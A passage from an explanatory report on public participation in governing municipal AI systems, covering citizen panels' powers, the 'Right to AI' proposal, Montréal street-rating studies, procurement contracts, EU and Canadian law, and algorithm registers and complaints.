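Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process that effectively represents oppressed groups will probably help against injustice, but they concede that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination. Amsterdam needed statistical tests to find out which groups the software and the caseworkers wrongly flagged most often. The tests could not determine which measure of fairness to use or whether the checks were worth doing, so the city also needed the claimants' views.

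### When a panel and the government disagree

In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein proposed a "ladder of citizen participation" that ranks forms of involvement by how much power they give people. At the bottom, officials manipulate the public. Informing and consulting people are higher, but Arnstein considered them tokenism because officials can ignore what they hear. At the top, citizens share or control decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that real control would include the power to refuse a system, which participants in AI projects often lack.

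Meetings can look much the same however much power the participants have, and the extent of that power becomes clear only when they disagree with the government. For example, a panel of residents might want the signals near the town's clinic set to Slow, while the council wants them set to Fast.

| Panel's power | Result if the signals are now on Slow | Result if the signals are now on Fast |
|---|---|---|
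| Consultation | Council switches to Fast | Fast stays |
| Delay | Council must wait and vote again before switching | Fast stays |
| Veto | Slow stays | Fast stays |
| Co-decision | Slow stays until both agree to change it | Fast stays until both agree to change it |
| Panel decides | Slow stays | Panel switches to Slow |

The panel's veto, like a veto for the slow walkers, is useless if the signals already run on Fast. Co-decision at least lets the panel make proposals that the council has to negotiate over, but the existing setting stays in place if the talks fail. A town that wants real co-decision should agree beforehand on a way to break a deadlock, such as a referendum or an arbitrator.

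An elected council has a good claim to the final decision on a service that everyone pays for, because voters can't remove a panel. But the council should have to overrule the panel in public. A panel's objection could, for example, delay a launch for three months and force a recorded vote by elected members. In Amsterdam, that would have brought Smart Check to a council vote in 2022. A full veto is easier to justify for a group with authority of its own, such as an Indigenous people whose land a project would affect.

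### The "Right to AI"

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", which would entitle people to help govern the AI systems that shape their lives. They base it on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape their city instead of leaving it to planners and markets. Existing rights to an explanation, or to contest a decision, mostly help individuals with particular results, while the Right to AI would give communities power over a system's objectives, use of data and permitted risks.

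Four arguments support the proposal. People should have input into public decisions that affect them. Models trained on large datasets can miss the values of minorities. If a few organisations control AI, they may narrow the range of views people encounter. Finally, the data comes from the public, so communities should share control of it. This last argument suits public infrastructure well, since software that manages electricity may learn from every household's meter.

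Mushkani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers.

| Tier | Who controls the system | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-based | Developers | Use the service and fill in optional surveys |
| Private organisation-led | Companies | Give feedback that companies may use |
| Government-controlled | Public agencies | Rely on legal standards and take part in consultations |
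| Citizen-controlled | Communities | Own data together and oversee use and audits through assemblies |

This ranking suits a commercial chatbot better than a traffic signal. A town that moved control of its signals from an elected council to a volunteer assembly would rise a tier, even if the volunteers represented fewer residents. Mushkani and colleagues partly allow for this problem. They want specialists to guide technical details in fields such as aviation and see local participation as a complement to central regulation.

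They also review nine participatory projects and find that many shared knowledge more than power. In WeBuildAI, one of the more encouraging projects, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for distributing donations. In a test on past data, the algorithm gave organisations serving poorer communities with limited access to food a higher priority than staff had given them. This suggests that participation can improve results, at least when the people involved broadly share a goal.

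### What the Montréal studies found

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) turns the Right to AI into a set of rules for cities, based on two studies with community organisations in Montréal. In the first study, Street Review, 28 residents described in interviews what makes a street inclusive or exclusionary. Mushkani sorted more than 600 of these descriptions into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve participants then rated photographs of streets, discussed them in small groups and gave each photograph a group rating.

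According to Mushkani's thesis, people agreed more about some features visible in a photograph than about social qualities such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but left real disagreements. As they talked, people reinterpreted the criteria or noticed different details, so the group ratings were not just averages of the individual ones. A city would therefore get different results from a survey than from a discussion, even with the same people and streets.

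Mushkani used 120 rated images to train a model, which then scored 45,000 street images. On test images it had not learned from, the model explained 89% of the variation in ratings. It gives separate scores for six groups of residents, so an average doesn't hide a street's low score from one group. However, only 12 people supplied the ratings, an average of two per group if each belonged to just one, so the scores may reflect individual tastes. Photographs also don't reliably show harassment or policing, which can make people feel unwelcome on an attractive street.

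The second study, LIVS, used preferences from 18 people to produce the locally tuned image generator. Most of the workshop's comparisons for that generator were neutral. Mushkani treats neutral answers as useful evidence because they were more common when two pictures looked alike or the question needed context that a picture couldn't provide. His margin of error for the neutral share, about 2 percentage points either way, is probably too small because it treats the 2,100 comparisons as independent, although only 25 people made them. The study also found that requests for "safe" places could produce pictures with police in them, which would not make everyone feel safer. Preference scores can miss this problem.

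Mushkani recommends that cities keep a "value register", a public record of where residents agree on how to measure a quality and where they still disagree. A standing panel of residents would update it and could recommend pausing a system, revising it, or returning to an earlier version. Council committees would have to approve any change in a system's scope, and officials could not use street scores to make decisions about individuals. Although the proposal uses the word "right", the panel's role is closer to consultation than a veto. The studies tested ways of collecting residents' judgments, so they do not show whether a city would follow these rules when they became inconvenient.

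### Values that come with a contract

Cities buy many of their AI systems, and a supplier may have made important choices before officials see the product. In *Making the case for public participation in AI procurement*, Davies compares buying AI to building a road, because later services depend on the system and it can be hard to change. His example is AI-based case management in social work. In an office that works mostly on paper, families, staff and managers can negotiate a new way of doing things. When software controls the workflow, they may have to go through whoever manages the technology contract.

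The public therefore needs a say before the city invites bids. Suppose two suppliers offer the town signal software at the same price. Compared with Slow, supplier A's software would save drivers 900 minutes a day, but slow walkers would lose 1,200. Supplier B's would save drivers 600 minutes without delaying the walkers. If the town scores bids only on drivers' time, A wins by 900 to 600. If it counts everyone's minutes equally, B wins by 600 to −300. By choosing the scoring formula, the town chooses between the drivers and the walkers, probably without a public debate.

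Contracts can also keep these choices open after the purchase. Mushkani's thesis proposes clauses on disclosure, auditor access, data, updates and end dates. For the signals, the town could require the supplier to publish the scoring formula, record how long pedestrians wait, and let the town change the weights without a new fee. The supplier should also have to report any update that changes the balance between drivers and pedestrians, and hand over the data when the contract ends.

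Suppliers will probably charge more for such terms, and a small town may have little power to insist on them. Several towns could buy together to gain bargaining power, but they would have to agree on the terms. Maas and Moreno Inglés would go further and explore other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives. A town that owned its software could change the formula without asking a supplier, but it would need staff who knew how. Davies cautions against treating AI as a special case, since public involvement can also improve other kinds of public purchasing.

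### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law gives affected people much less power than these proposals would. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 27 of the AI Act. It requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use many kinds of high-risk AI. They have to describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it might harm them, and how staff will oversee it. They also have to plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how to handle complaints.

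Article 27 requires officials to list the affected groups but not to consult anyone. Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that the Act's introductory text says only that officials "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate.

The article also exempts the Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure, which covers safety components used in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A city must therefore assess software that decides who is eligible for welfare, but it can comply with Article 27 without assessing who waits longest at its crossings. School hours are not on the high-risk list at all, because its section on education covers matters such as admissions and exams.

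Even for welfare, the duty does not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed the main deadline for this class of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Act as a whole will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the changes mainly bought time.

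The delay does give officials time to improve the assessment. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire that will help public bodies comply with Article 27. If the final version had officials record what each affected group told them, as well as name the groups, it would encourage consultation without a change in the law.

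The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, which must manage the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider, "where appropriate", the views of people whose rights AI may affect. This is closer to a duty to hear people, but "where appropriate" leaves governments a lot of discretion. The Council's assessment method, HUDERIA, includes a process for engaging stakeholders and steps for analysing and reducing risks, but it is only guidance, and states may use other methods.

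Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal institutions that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Before using such a system, they have to complete an impact assessment and publish the results. They also have to explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge an outcome. The assessment includes questions about consultation, but the directive has no general requirement that officials hear from affected groups before choosing a system's values. It also does not cover cities such as Montréal.

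Even a strict duty to consult would leave officials free to carry on as planned. To give participation the legal force that Maas and Moreno Inglés want, a law would also have to specify what happens when the affected people object, such as a delay or a public vote.

### Registers and appeals

A public register lists the algorithms that an authority uses, so that people can find out about them and object. The study by de Troya and colleagues examined in detail the entry for Avola, software that applies welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The eight participants were four members of the city's staff, two people from the office of the municipal ombudsman (who handles disputes between residents and the city), and two from civil society organisations. Six of them mapped who controls the system and where it could go wrong.

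The register reported that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not who took part or what they found. The researchers were able to read the rights assessment, which answered a question about error measures by describing errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". One of the ombudsman's staff thought the register gave an illusion of explaining the system, and was more interested in how the system affected people. The researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights, but nobody could check this using the register.

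Complaints about Avola go to the caseworker responsible for the case, and de Troya and colleagues warn that the city may not analyse them together. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly rejects 40 people a year, and ten of them complain, each to a different caseworker. Even if all ten caseworkers corrected their decisions, the rule would still wrongly reject another 40 people the next year.

To prevent this, a city could count successful complaints about each system and review that system's rules once the count passed a set threshold. Mushkani similarly proposes treating a cluster of complaints that points to systematic harm as grounds for pausing a system. A low threshold would let a few determined people force constant reviews, while a high one would exclude small groups, who can never file many complaints. The city could instead use the share of affected people who complain, or let the ombudsman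 order a review after a single serious case.

Appeals about individual decisions don't help slow walkers at traffic signals, because the software never issues a decision about a particular person. The town would need to accept complaints about the setting itself, and its register would need to include more than the software's name and purpose. A useful entry would give the scoring formula, the weight of a pedestrian's minute, the average wait for each group, and the date when councillors last voted on them. It would also give the date of the next vote, so that walkers would know when they could try to change the setting.
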